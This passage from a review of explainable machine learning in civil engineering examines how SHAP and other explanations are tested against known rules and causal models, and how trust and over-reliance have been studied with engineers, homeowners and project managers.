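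An engineer checking whether a strength model relies on the wrong ingredient should therefore use the interventional calculation. The conditional calculation may be better for a laboratory choosing which ingredients to study next, since it is less likely to miss an ingredient that the model happened not to use. But it would also assign importance to an ingredient that has no effect but always accompanies one that does, so the laboratory would still have to vary the two separately.

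## Tests against known answers and causal models

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, so a stricter check compares an explanation with an answer obtained another way, such as a rule built into the data or a causal diagram.

### Planting a known rule

Analysts can rarely calculate exact conditional Shapley values from real data, because they would have to estimate the expected prediction for every subset of inputs. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) offers artificial datasets in which the researcher chooses how the inputs vary together, so the exact values can be calculated and compared with those from an explanation method. Researchers can then raise the correlation between inputs to see which methods become inaccurate.

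*IG2* (2024) describes five scores for these datasets, one of which is the correlation between an explanation's shares and the exact ones. If the exact shares are 6, 3 and 1 MPa, an explanation of 5, 4 and 1 MPa has a correlation of 0.92 with them. An explanation of 12, 6 and 2 MPa has a correlation of 1, although every share is double the true value. An engineer should therefore also ask for the average error in MPa.

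*XAI-Units* (2025) and *AttributionLab* (2023) both point out that a model trained on data with a planted rule may not learn that rule. For example, if a researcher's formula makes strength depend only on water, but superplasticizer rises whenever water falls, a trained model may use both inputs. An explanation that credits both is then faithful to the model, but scoring it against the formula would wrongly penalize it. *XAI-Units* recommends pairing the data with handcrafted models, whose workings the researcher knows. A trained model is still worth testing, but a failure could come from either the model or the explanation.

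A brief search found no civil engineering studies that scored explanations against a planted rule, only general benchmarks. The closest check described so far is by Jain and colleagues, who compared predicted retrofit savings with a physics simulation but did not score the SHAP values.

Such a test would be easy to run for concrete. A researcher could keep the recipes in the public file, including their correlations, and replace the measured strengths with values from Abrams' law plus some random error. With the constants used earlier (100 MPa and 5), lowering the water-cement ratio from 0.6 to 0.4 should raise the predicted strength by 14.5 MPa, and changing the amount of stone should not affect it. If SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to stone, the researcher could change the amount of stone in the model's input to find out whether the error came from the model or from SHAP.

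### Removing inputs

Another of the five scores comes from remove-and-retrain. The researcher deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. Several studies described earlier retrained models on fewer inputs, though mostly to simplify the models.

SHAP ranked the location inputs highest in the Latvian retrofit classifier, but removing them and retraining barely changed its accuracy. This doesn't prove SHAP wrong, because the first network may well have relied on location while the second found the same information in other inputs or did without it. Retraining measures whether the data contain a substitute for an input, but not whether the original model used that input.

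Chen and colleagues, in their work on loan defaults, altered the inputs without retraining, which tests the original model. The studies of concrete, retrofit and excavation described above do not report such a test, although it needs only the trained model and a few minutes of computing.

### Synthetic data without a known rule

Synthetic data do not always come with a known answer. *Investigating the Sulfate Attack of Concrete Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Ba Ragaa, Al-Neshawy and Noureldin, 2025) covers concrete for Finnish nuclear waste repositories, where sulfate in groundwater can react with the cement and crack the concrete. The study used 7,000 data points that a generative adversarial network produced from 172 real ones. The inputs describe the mix, the sulfate solution, the storage time and the measurement depth, and the output is the sulfate content at that depth.

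Ba Ragaa and colleagues' XGBoost model had a test R² of 0.956 and an RMSE of 0.112. They applied partial dependence plots, SHAP and LIME, and concluded that exposure conditions mattered far more than the concrete mix. They noted that the SHAP and partial dependence results generally agreed. But the model was fitted to patterns in 172 data points and contains no stated rule for how sulfate enters concrete, so there was no known answer to score the explanations against.

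The low importance of the mix may also reflect the data. In the four samples listed in the paper, the water-binder ratio ranges only from 0.49 to 0.52, while the concentration of the solution varies almost fourfold. Cement and fly ash add up to 100 in all four, so the model can use either one in place of the other.

In a simpler version of the problem, where sulfate only diffused into the concrete, at a constant rate and from a solution of constant concentration, the content at 20 mm after four years would equal the content at 10 mm after one year. Researchers could simulate data from the diffusion equation and check whether a model and its explanations reproduce this known relationship between depth and time.

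*Estimating compressive strength of CO2 incorporated concrete with data augmentation* uses two generative models to expand a dataset of 270 experimental rows. As in the similar study by Ba Ragaa and colleagues, the synthetic data imitate real data instead of following a known formula.

### Three variables and a confounder

Even an explanation that passes every test of faithfulness may not identify causes. *Causality, Causal Discovery, and Causal Inference in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that strengthens 716 concrete beams with either a new polymer system or an old crack filler and records how many improve.

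| | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 243 of 280 (87%) |
| Branch B | 190 of 262 (73%) | 60 of 87 (69%) |
| Both branches | 271 of 349 (78%) | 303 of 367 (83%) |

The new system does better in each branch but worse overall. Branch B uses it on most of its beams, and beams in Branch B improve less often whichever system they get. The branch is a confounder, a common cause of the other two variables:

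$$\text{system}\;\leftarrow\;\text{branch}\;\rightarrow\;\text{improvement},\qquad \text{system}\;\rightarrow\;\text{improvement}$$

Suppose an analyst trains a model with the system as its only input. The model predicts a 78% chance of improvement for the new system, compared with an average of 80%, so SHAP attributes about −2.5 percentage points to the new system. This value describes the model exactly, but relying on it would lead the firm to choose the worse system.

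To estimate what would happen if every beam received the new system, Naser weights each branch's result by its share of all beams:

$$P(\text{improved}\mid do(\text{new}))=\sum_{b}P(\text{improved}\mid \text{new},b)\,P(b)$$

The term $do(\text{new})$ means that someone imposes the new system rather than observing which beams have it. The result is 83% for the new system and 78% for the old one, so the new system is 5 percentage points better.

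This calculation is right only if the diagram is right. Suppose the rows of the table instead grouped beams by whether their cracks had closed after a month. Crack closure is a result of the treatment, so holding it constant would remove part of the effect the firm wants to measure. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so the firm can't use them to choose the right calculation. If nobody had recorded the branch, no explanation method could have recovered the correct sign from the totals.

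Naser points out that XAI explains a prediction in terms of the data, which may be incomplete or contain confounders. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) describes a more modest use for explanations, which is to identify experiments worth running.

### Recovering the diagram from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows from the data. Naser tested two of them. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works by elimination:

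1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or once other variables are held constant.
3. Look for two unlinked variables that both connect to a third. If they become dependent once the third is known, point both arrows at it.
4. Add any further arrows that follow from these, and leave the remaining links without a direction.

The other algorithm, FGES, scores whole diagrams by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for each extra link. In their basic form, both algorithms assume that the data include every common cause of the variables.

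Naser first tested the two algorithms on a problem with a known answer. The bending moment $M$ that a steel beam can resist is its plastic modulus $Z$, which depends on the shape of the section, times the steel's yield strength $f_y$. Naser calculated $M$ for every W-shaped section in the American steel manual in two grades of steel, and both algorithms recovered the correct causal diagram, $Z\rightarrow M\leftarrow f_y$.

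This is close to the easiest case for causal discovery. Every section appears in both grades, so shape and strength are independent by design, and there is no measurement error. Two independent causes of one effect are also the only three-variable pattern that step 3 can fully orient.

The second test concerned spalling, in which pieces of concrete break off a column in a fire. An earlier machine-learning model by Naser and a colleague had ranked the thickness of the concrete cover first, followed by concrete strength, column width, amount of steel and load. Naser ran both algorithms on the same data, with and without the engineering constraint that spalling is the outcome and the other variables don't cause each other.

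With the constraint, PC linked spalling to cover, strength, width and steel but not to load, and could not determine the direction of every link. FGES found only one direct cause, the cover. Without the constraint, both algorithms produced complete diagrams, but these disagreed. Naser judged the unconstrained PC diagram closest to published research on spalling, but did not measure how close it was. Oddly, this best match came from a run without the engineering constraint. Other algorithms suggested unmeasured common causes, which Naser left for later work.

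In *Discovering causal models for structural, construction and defense-related engineering phenomena*, Naser (2025) extended the work to four algorithms and four problems. The algorithms were PC, FCI (which allows for unmeasured common causes), GES (a score-based search like FGES) and GRaSP (which looks for the ordering of variables that needs the fewest arrows). The problems were the capacity of members under axial load, the fire resistance of structural members, the shear strength of beams and the resistance of walls to blast. Naser reports that this approach can discover both complete and partial causal models, and proposes two metrics for judging the algorithms. A partial model can still be useful, but an engineer needs the direction of its arrows to know the effect of changing an input.

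*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave less encouraging results. It compared 18 methods on datasets that included the public concrete dataset. Each diagram was scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of proposed arrows that are correct and the share of correct arrows that the method found.

| Method | F1 on the public concrete data | F1 on data from scientific formulas |
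|---|---|---|
| IGSP, the best on concrete | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Control with a random order of variables | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.00 | 0.24 |

An F1 of zero means that no arrow matched the reference. Experts drew the reference diagram for concrete, so it may contain errors, but everyone agrees that the ingredients and age affect strength, not the reverse. For the second column, Li and colleagues built 100 simulated systems around known scientific and engineering equations, so the correct diagrams are known. The best method on these systems, a large pretrained model called FoundCause, reached an F1 of 0.52, but it averaged 0.21 on 13 real datasets.

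### SHAP with arrows

Once researchers have a diagram, they can build it into SHAP. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, explains causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020. The formula for the shares stays the same, but the expected prediction for a subset $S$ becomes

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Setting an input now also changes any variable downstream of it in the diagram. In an invented model, predicted strength depends only on water and falls by 0.3 MPa for each extra kilogram. Each extra kilogram of superplasticizer goes with 10 kg less water. A mix with 2 kg more superplasticizer and 20 kg less water than average therefore has a predicted strength 6 MPa above average.

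| Calculation | Share of superplasticizer | Share of water |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional SHAP | 3 | 3 |
| Causal, if superplasticizer determines water | 3 | 3 |
| Causal, if water determines superplasticizer | 0 | 6 |
| Causal, if something else determines both | 0 | 6 |

If the additive allows the laboratory to use less water, it should get some of the credit. The model and the mix are the same in every row, so the causal shares can only be as accurate as the diagram.

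In *Time series prediction of tunnel boring machine (TBM) performance during excavation* (*Automation in Construction*, 2023), Wang, Zhang and Fu combined causal discovery with SHAP on a tunnel in Singapore. They used a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to predict thrust and soil pressure in real time. R² was 0.914 for thrust and 0.918 for soil pressure. According to SHAP, thrust responded more to the machine's other readings, and soil pressure more to historical data.

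Bucur reports that their diagram came from Direct-LiNGAM, a version of the LiNGAM method in the table above. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear, that random errors do not follow a bell curve, that no common cause is missing and that no effect loops back to its cause. The last two assumptions are hard to accept for a tunnelling machine, because the ground affects almost every reading and the driver reacts to those readings.

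The published results do not independently test whether the arrows in the causal diagram are correct. Wang and colleagues found that the causal discovery step made training 8.8% faster on average, but dropping inputs can speed up training even if the reasons for dropping them are wrong. A better test would be to change the thrust on a planned schedule and see whether the variables downstream of it in the diagram respond.

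Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-Guided Explainable Deep-Learning Model for Managing Tunnel-Induced Ground Settlement Risks*, used causality to choose the inputs to a neural network. A fuzzy system makes better use of limited monitoring data, a selection step keeps the inputs with strong causal effects on settlement risk, and an attention module weights those inputs inside the network.

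The causal information therefore comes from the selection step, not an experiment. Any such selection from monitoring records assumes that no important common cause is missing, or that the method can detect a missing one. In a case study by Liu and colleagues, the approach predicted settlement risk better and more robustly. This supports the predictions, but an input such as a crack gauge reading from a nearby wall can improve predictions without causing settlement. The attention weights also describe how the network weights its inputs rather than how the ground behaves.

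In *Causal discovery and reasoning for geotechnical risk analysis* (2025), the same researchers used causal discovery to explain predictions of tunnelling risk. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offered counterfactual explanations of settlement predictions. These explanations are correct about the ground only if the model has the causal effects right.

### The effect of another kilogram of cement

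Adıgüzel Tüylü, Tüylü and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Conditional Contribution of Cement Content to Concrete Strength*, estimated a causal effect directly. Their article in *Buildings* uses an R-learner, which works in three steps:

1. Predict strength from the rest of the mix and the age, leaving out cement.
2. Predict the amount of cement from the same inputs.
3. Compare the errors of the two predictions. If mixes with more cement than expected are also stronger than expected, attribute the extra strength to the cement.

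The effect $\tau$ may differ between mixes, and the method chooses it to minimise

$$\sum_i\Bigl[(Y_i-\hat m(X_i))-\tau(X_i)\,(T_i-\hat e(X_i))\Bigr]^2$$

where $Y$ is strength, $T$ is cement, $X$ is everything else, and $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ are the two predictions. For example, a mix with 340 kg of cement where the method expects 300, and a strength of 45.4 MPa where it expects 40, suggests an effect of 5.4/40, or 0.135 MPa per kilogram.

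The average effect was 0.136 MPa per kilogram of cement in a cubic metre of concrete (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.143), so an extra 50 kg would add about 7 MPa. The effect ranged from −0.027 at the 5th percentile to 0.370 at the 95th, and was close to zero or negative in some mixes with a lot of water. Adıgüzel Tüylü and colleagues then applied SHAP to the estimated effect instead of the strength to show when extra cement is worthwhile, which is much closer to what a mix designer needs to know.

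The R-learner assumes a causal diagram rather than discovering one. In that diagram, the recorded mix and age include every common cause of cement content and strength. If laboratories that use more cement also cure their samples better, and the data don't record curing, the estimate of cement's effect is too high. The estimate stayed stable when Adıgüzel Tüylü and colleagues varied how they divided the data and trimmed extreme cases. These checks would detect a fragile calculation, but they would miss an unrecorded common cause because it would bias every version in much the same way.

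It is also unclear what "more cement" means. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) notes that in the public concrete dataset it is hard to change one ingredient without changing the others, because the quantities are per cubic metre. An analysis that holds the other ingredients constant describes a change that a laboratory can hardly make, and has to rely on whatever small variation in cement remains.

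With the constants used earlier, Abrams' law and the Chinese standard imply gains of 0.09 to 0.16 MPa per kilogram, so the average estimate is plausible. The finding about wet mixes contradicts the SHAP result of Fu and colleagues, in which cement helped more when the mix was wet. The four-recipe experiment proposed for their claim would test both findings.

Adıgüzel Tüylü (2026), in *Physicochemical evaluation of fly ash utilization in cemented paste backfill (CPB) systems*, applied causal machine learning to 116 experimental mixes of mine waste and cement. *A novel ensemble regressor and causal analysis for predicting the compressive strength*, about steel-fibre concrete, infers a causal diagram from the data, then fixes variables at their minimum, mean and maximum to test how strength responds. One variable, total binder, is a sum of other ingredients, so some arrows in the diagram may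 reflect that sum rather than chemistry.

### How far design equations reach

Engineers could argue that mechanics and design equations already tell them the causes, so they don't need algorithms to find them. Naser largely agrees, and writes that domain knowledge can aid or even replace a causal investigation. In Naser's example, a steel beam of grade A992 fails at a moment of 361.6 kN·m. A992 has a yield strength of about 345 MPa and the weaker A36 has 250 MPa, so the same beam in A36 would fail at about 262 kN·m, roughly 100 kN·m lower. If a trained model's prediction falls by only 40 kN·m when an engineer changes the grade, the model is wrong, even if its ranking of inputs looks sensible.

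This test is much stricter than checking that steel strength ranks high, and researchers could use it wherever a reliable equation exists. They can also use mechanics for partial checks, such as the one Piscitelli and colleagues made on exposed surface and heat loss.

An equation that covers the whole problem makes the trained model largely unnecessary. Researchers use machine learning when the equations are incomplete or disagree. For example, Abrams' law and the Chinese standard disagree about the effect of extra cement in wet mixes. Many design equations are curves fitted to laboratory tests, and some include safety margins, so a model that disagrees with one may be more accurate. If the model was trained on the same tests, agreement is also weak evidence that the model is right.

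Engineers can still test a model in the simple cases that mechanics covers and reject it if it fails. Passing is only weak evidence that the model will be right in harder cases. A model might correctly predict the strength of ordinary columns at room temperature but be wrong about which of them will spall in a fire. There is no accepted equation for spalling, and Naser's algorithms identified different causes.

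## Studies with engineers, owners and site staff

To judge how useful explanations are, construction researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions and have not measured their decisions.

### Homeowners' ratings of seven displays

Leuthe and colleagues studied how understandable and trustworthy different explanations of a home's predicted energy use seem to property owners. They started with records of 25,000 German one- and two-family houses and had 20,421 left after cleaning the data. The 22 inputs describe the building, including its living area, windows and boiler. The output is yearly energy use per square metre, adjusted for the weather.

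They trained three readable models: a linear regression, a decision tree with at most five levels, and QLattice, a program that searches for a short formula. They also trained a neural network and explained it with partial dependence plots (PDP), accumulated local effects (ALE), LIME and SHAP, for seven displays in all. The neural network had an RMSE of 43.67 kWh/m², about 4% lower than the 45.33 to 45.55 of the readable models. All four models had a typical error of nearly a third of the average consumption (139 kWh/m²).

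In an online survey, 137 respondents each rated all seven displays, in random order and with a note on how to read each one. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they responded to four statements:

1. They understood how the model works and how the inputs affect energy use.
2. The explanation was satisfying.
3. They could trust the model's predictions because of the explanation.
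4. They would feel confident if the explanation justified a recommended measure.

Leuthe and colleagues averaged the first two ratings into a score for satisfaction and the last two into a score for perceived fidelity.

| Display | Model it explains | Satisfaction | Perceived fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Itself | 5.65 | 4.77 | 5.21 |
| Linear regression | Itself | 5.42 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
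| PDP | Neural network | 5.10 | 4.92 | 5.01 |
| SHAP | Neural network | 4.92 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| LIME | Neural network | 4.78 | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| ALE | Neural network | 4.61 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| QLattice | Itself | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.28 |

The perceived fidelity scores don't measure faithfulness. The QLattice formula is the model itself, yet it scored lowest, while the neural network's partial dependence plot scored highest. Respondents had no way to compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, and neither statement required them to.

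PDP also scored higher than ALE by a statistically significant margin, although ALE may be more technically correct because it handles correlated inputs better. Leuthe and colleagues report only weak correlations in their data, so both curves may be close to right here. Respondents could not take the methods' limits into account because the survey did not mention them. Leuthe and colleagues assumed that none of the explanations was misleading, because the methods agreed on the important inputs and their trends. They could have added an eighth display with a deliberately false explanation to see whether respondents rated it lower.

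The survey didn't test decisions either, because nobody had to choose a retrofit. The researchers could at least have asked a simple question with a right answer and counted the correct responses for each display. In the linear regression, for example, triple glazing lowers the prediction by 12.7 kWh/m² and additional exterior insulation by 11.3, so they could have asked which of the two lowers it more.

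Respondents also never saw the neural network without an explanation, so the ratings can't show that explaining it made people more willing to accept it. The 10% improvement Leuthe and colleagues report is the difference between PDP and ALE. They recommend the neural network with a suitable explanation method for people who know little about machine learning. But the decision tree was nearly as accurate and had the highest overall rating, so the survey could equally support using the tree.

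The respondents were 30 years old on average, and only 17% were over 40. Five percent claimed expert knowledge of energy in buildings, and another 18% claimed advanced knowledge. Leuthe and colleagues acknowledge that this group does not fully represent homeowners. Knowledge of machine learning seems to affect the ratings. The 15 self-described experts in machine learning gave the decision tree 5.85 and ALE 4.13, while the 50 people with no knowledge of it gave them 4.84 and 4.54.

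### Trust in a scaffolding safety tool

In a 2024 experiment, *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States*, researchers assigned participants to four groups, each using a different version of a tool that assesses whether a scaffolding design is safe. The versions differed in how much of the work they automated and how openly they showed their logic. The researchers measured trust, mental workload and situational awareness with questionnaires and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Participants also rated the tool's explainability and usability, and their satisfaction with it.

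Participants trusted the more transparent tool significantly more and rated its performance higher. The level of automation made no significant difference, but the benefits of transparency tended to be clearer when automation was low. Because the groups used different versions of the tool, the study provides better evidence of an effect than the retrofit survey.

However, more trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable. If a tool approves an unsafe scaffold and explains its reasoning clearly, a user may trust it more and check the design less. The researchers do not list how many unsafe designs participants caught, the outcome a site manager would most want to know. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) also reports that research on trust in construction has mostly concerned robots and collaborative AI.

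### Why a manager rejected sound advice

Mahmoudi Moghaddam (2026) interviewed ten construction project managers in Finland, with 6 to 21 years of experience, for a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, *A Trust-Based Framework for Explainable AI in Project Management Information Systems*. The interviews covered the software that managers use for schedules, budgets and documents, which increasingly includes AI forecasts and recommendations.

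One manager described a system that recommended speeding up concrete pours because of the weather forecast. The manager rejected the advice as "technically sound but practically impossible" because a local event had closed a road that week and made the site hard to reach.

SHAP could not have revealed this problem, because the road closure was evidently not among the model's inputs. An explanation might still have helped a manager who didn't know about the closure. If it listed only weather and curing conditions, the manager might have noticed that access was missing. Researchers could test whether managers notice such gaps.

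The managers wanted to see the main factors behind a recommendation, how certain the system was, and a chart they could read quickly. For major decisions, they wanted more detail to be available. They also wanted to be able to justify their decisions, because they remain responsible when the advice is wrong. One complained of a system that reported 95% confidence when everyone knew it was a guess. A firm can check such figures against its own records, since about 95 of every 100 forecasts made with 95% confidence should come true.

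Several managers said they trust advice more when it matches their experience. But a wrong recommendation can also match a manager's habits, and advice that matches the existing plan doesn't change it. Another manager said that unexpected advice is a reason to investigate, and that investigating often reveals factors they had overlooked.

The managers gave their accounts from memory, and one researcher coded them all. Mahmoudi Moghaddam counted 98 passages about what builds trust, but 46 of them came from two of the ten managers, so the counts are a poor measure of how many managers shared a view. The thesis also says in one place that all the interviews were audio-recorded and in another that none were, so the quotations may not be exact.

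Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, asked energy specialists about forecasts of household consumption. Only about six people completed the questionnaire (the paper gives inconsistent numbers). They were willing to give up some accuracy for a clearer explanation, and they valued charts of feature importance and counterfactuals. These preferences are a reasonable starting point for designing a display, but people may prefer a display that does not help them make good decisions.

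### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right and whether people accepted it. In a hypothetical example, engineers review 100 designs with a model that judges 80 of them correctly. Each design is either safe or unsafe, so an engineer who rejects a wrong judgement reaches the right one.

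| | Model's judgement only | Judgement and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements accepted, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong judgements rejected, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 80 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy from 78% to 80%, but the engineers now accept 16 of the model's wrong judgements instead of 10. If those judgements passed unsafe designs as safe, the site has become more dangerous. The engineers are also no more accurate than the model alone.

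Experiments outside construction suggest that some explanations may not protect people from an AI's mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants made predictions with and without AI support. When the AI was wrong, those who saw feature-based explanations were less accurate than people working without AI. Explanations that showed similar examples helped participants stay accurate when the AI was wrong and rely on it more when it was right. The difference matters for construction because SHAP and LIME are feature-based.

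In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a randomised experiment, reliance was no better with feature-based explanations, examples or both than with advice alone. The two experiments therefore have conflicting results for examples, but neither showed a benefit from feature-based explanations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly reports from earlier controlled studies that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that measures that force people to think may reduce over-reliance but demand more effort.

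One likely reason is that explanations are often hard to check. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, explanations in experiments with hard tasks were often as complex as the tasks themselves. A SHAP chart for a concrete mix has the same problem. An engineer who sees +13 MPa for the water-cement ratio can't easily verify it, but can quickly compare the mix with a similar one that a laboratory has already tested for strength.

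In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). Using the explanations was associated with higher stated reliance, while using the underlying evidence was associated with lower. This doesn't show that looking at evidence makes people more sceptical, because people who are already sceptical may be more likely to check it. One participant described checking the AI's claims because of a lack of trust in it.

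Engineers may also not behave like the participants in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and all four studies that did not find the bias were of this kind. An engineer who is legally responsible for a design has a strong reason to check the advice, but may be short of time.

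### Experiments with inspectors and tools in use

A brief search found no trial that measured engineers' accuracy, error detection or over-reliance with and without explanations. The closest work concerns bridge inspection. *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (2024) describes an experiment on the mistakes people make when inspecting bridges with drones and AI, but it focuses on physical and behavioural signs of error. *Evaluating Trust in AI-Assisted Bridge Inspection through VR* (2024) used virtual reality to study how people interact with AI tools for bridge maintenance, with explainability as one of its themes.

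*Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) shows how researchers can use eye tracking to measure missed defects in detail. Eight participants inspected a simulated bridge for up to 15 minutes. They each looked at 17 to 23 defects but photographed only 13 to 18. A participant may look at a crack without recognising it as damage, or recognise it and fail to photograph it. Adding AI advice to this task could show whether an explanation makes inspectors look at more of the bridge or helps them recognise what they see.

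Construction firms and public agencies use or develop AI tools. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Construction*, Love, Matthews and colleagues (2022) mention that the contractor Obayashi has used deep learning to evaluate the rock face in mountain tunnels, and that Skanska has looked at AI for moving heavy equipment. They also warn that a simplified explanation can give users a "false sense of comprehension". Caltrans, California's transport department, is developing software that finds possible cracks and corrosion on a bridge and displays them there as holograms. Murata and colleagues propose a tool for inspecting bridge decks in which the AI only suggests possible cracks. They point out that inspectors may trust AI too much or too little if they cannot anticipate when it will fail.

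None of these sources reports how explanations affected decisions in a tool that engineers use every day. A firm could collect this information without a special study by logging, for each recommendation, the prediction, the explanation shown, the engineer's decision and the measured outcome. Records of logins or user satisfaction would not be enough, because an engineer can use a tool daily and still accept its mistakes.

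### Counting tests on people

Tests with people are also rare in explainable AI research outside construction. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus index. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included one.

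The true share is probably much higher, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". A paper describing a survey of 50 engineers could easily use none of these combinations. The scaffolding experiment would not count among the 18,254 because its abstract does not mention AI.

Suh and colleagues put the share of papers that evaluated explanations with users at 0.7%, and argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had done so. Papers at leading conferences may be more thorough than average, so neither figure applies directly to construction. Naghdi and colleagues also found limited human evaluation in construction management, which suggests that such evaluation is scarce there even if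 0.7% is too low.

Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants whether something was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

### A framework for evidence

Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way for construction firms to decide which explanations to trust. Designers should start with what a particular user needs to know and why, choose an explanation method that serves this purpose, and gather evidence that the method works for that user. For a claim about causes, Love and colleagues require both a correlation and a known mechanism that could produce it.

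They adapt a ranking of evidence from other research, with ten levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews of randomised trials or other experiments |
| 2 | A randomised trial with practitioners and new cases in real settings |
| 3 | The same kind of study without randomisation |
| 4 | A randomised trial with practitioners and past cases in a simulated setting |
| 5–6 | Simulated settings without randomisation, with practitioners (5) or other participants (6) |
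| 7–8 | Tests of a model on outside data (7) or on held-back data from the same source (8) |
| 9–10 | Expert consensus (9), individual opinions and case examples (10) |

Most of the studies of concrete, retrofit and tunnelling would rank at level 8. The ranking is useful because it separates tests of a model from tests with the people who use it.

Love and colleagues also give a ranking specific to construction, which puts live sensor data first, expert judgement third, and feedback from subcontractors, clients and local residents last. This ranking is less convincing, because even very accurate data, such as readings from a vibration sensor, may be irrelevant to a decision. In the case of the concrete pours, the decisive fact was a road closure that the manager knew about but that was missing from the system's data.

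Love and colleagues have not tested the framework. They acknowledge that their arguments lack direct support from user data and case evidence, and they call for trials on construction sites. None of the user studies described here tests the framework either. The paper states that site managers interpret SHAP explanations correctly in only 60% of cases, but this figure is an illustration of what user testing might reveal and does not come from a study.

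They recommend comparing how well people perform realistic tasks with and without explanations. They cite a meta-analysis in which explanations in decision-support systems significantly improved performance, though the results varied with the type of explanation and the user. A trial in construction could therefore find a benefit, harm or no effect.

### A trial with practising engineers

Concrete would suit such a trial because laboratory tests can show whether an engineer's decision was right. Researchers could choose 24 mixes that were not in the model's training data and whose 28-day compressive strength a laboratory has already measured. For each mix, an engineer would see the recipe, the required strength and the model's prediction, then decide whether to approve the mix.

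The researchers would randomly assign engineers to three groups. One would see only the model's prediction, one would see the prediction with its SHAP values, and one would see the prediction with the three most similar past mixes and their measured strengths. Every engineer would first judge a few other mixes without the model, as a baseline.

Six of the 24 predictions should be wrong by enough to change the decision, and preferably these should be the model's own errors. Some of these six mixes should come with a note about a factor missing from the model's inputs, such as a cold curing room, to test whether engineers notice what an explanation leaves out. A few correct predictions should come with a false explanation. This part could follow *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which 136 participants identified bird species, and both incorrect explanations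 and the participants' expertise influenced how they relied on the AI.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong predictions that engineers accept. The researchers should also record how often engineers reject correct predictions and how long they take to decide. If the engineers also rated their displays on the four statements from the retrofit survey, the researchers could test whether the explanation engineers like best leads to the best decisions.

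The number of engineers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that engineers accept half of the wrong predictions without an explanation ($p_1=0.50$), and the researchers want to detect a fall to 35% ($p_2=0.35$). With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 167$$

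decisions about wrong predictions. Each engineer makes six of these, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the researchers need $1+(6-1)\times0.2=2$ times as many decisions, or 334. That means 56 engineers per group and 168 in all, somewhat more than the number of people in the retrofit survey. Comparing several pairs of groups would require more.

This would be a level 4 study in the ranking by Love and colleagues. Its main weakness is that a quarter of the predictions are wrong, which may make engineers more suspicious than they would be at work. A follow-up on real projects could avoid this. It would randomly choose which sites see explanations and keep all the normal safety checks. But if only 5% of predictions were wrong, each group would need about 6,700 decisions to include 334 about wrong predictions, and more after allowing for similarities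 within a site. Several contractors would probably have to pool their records.
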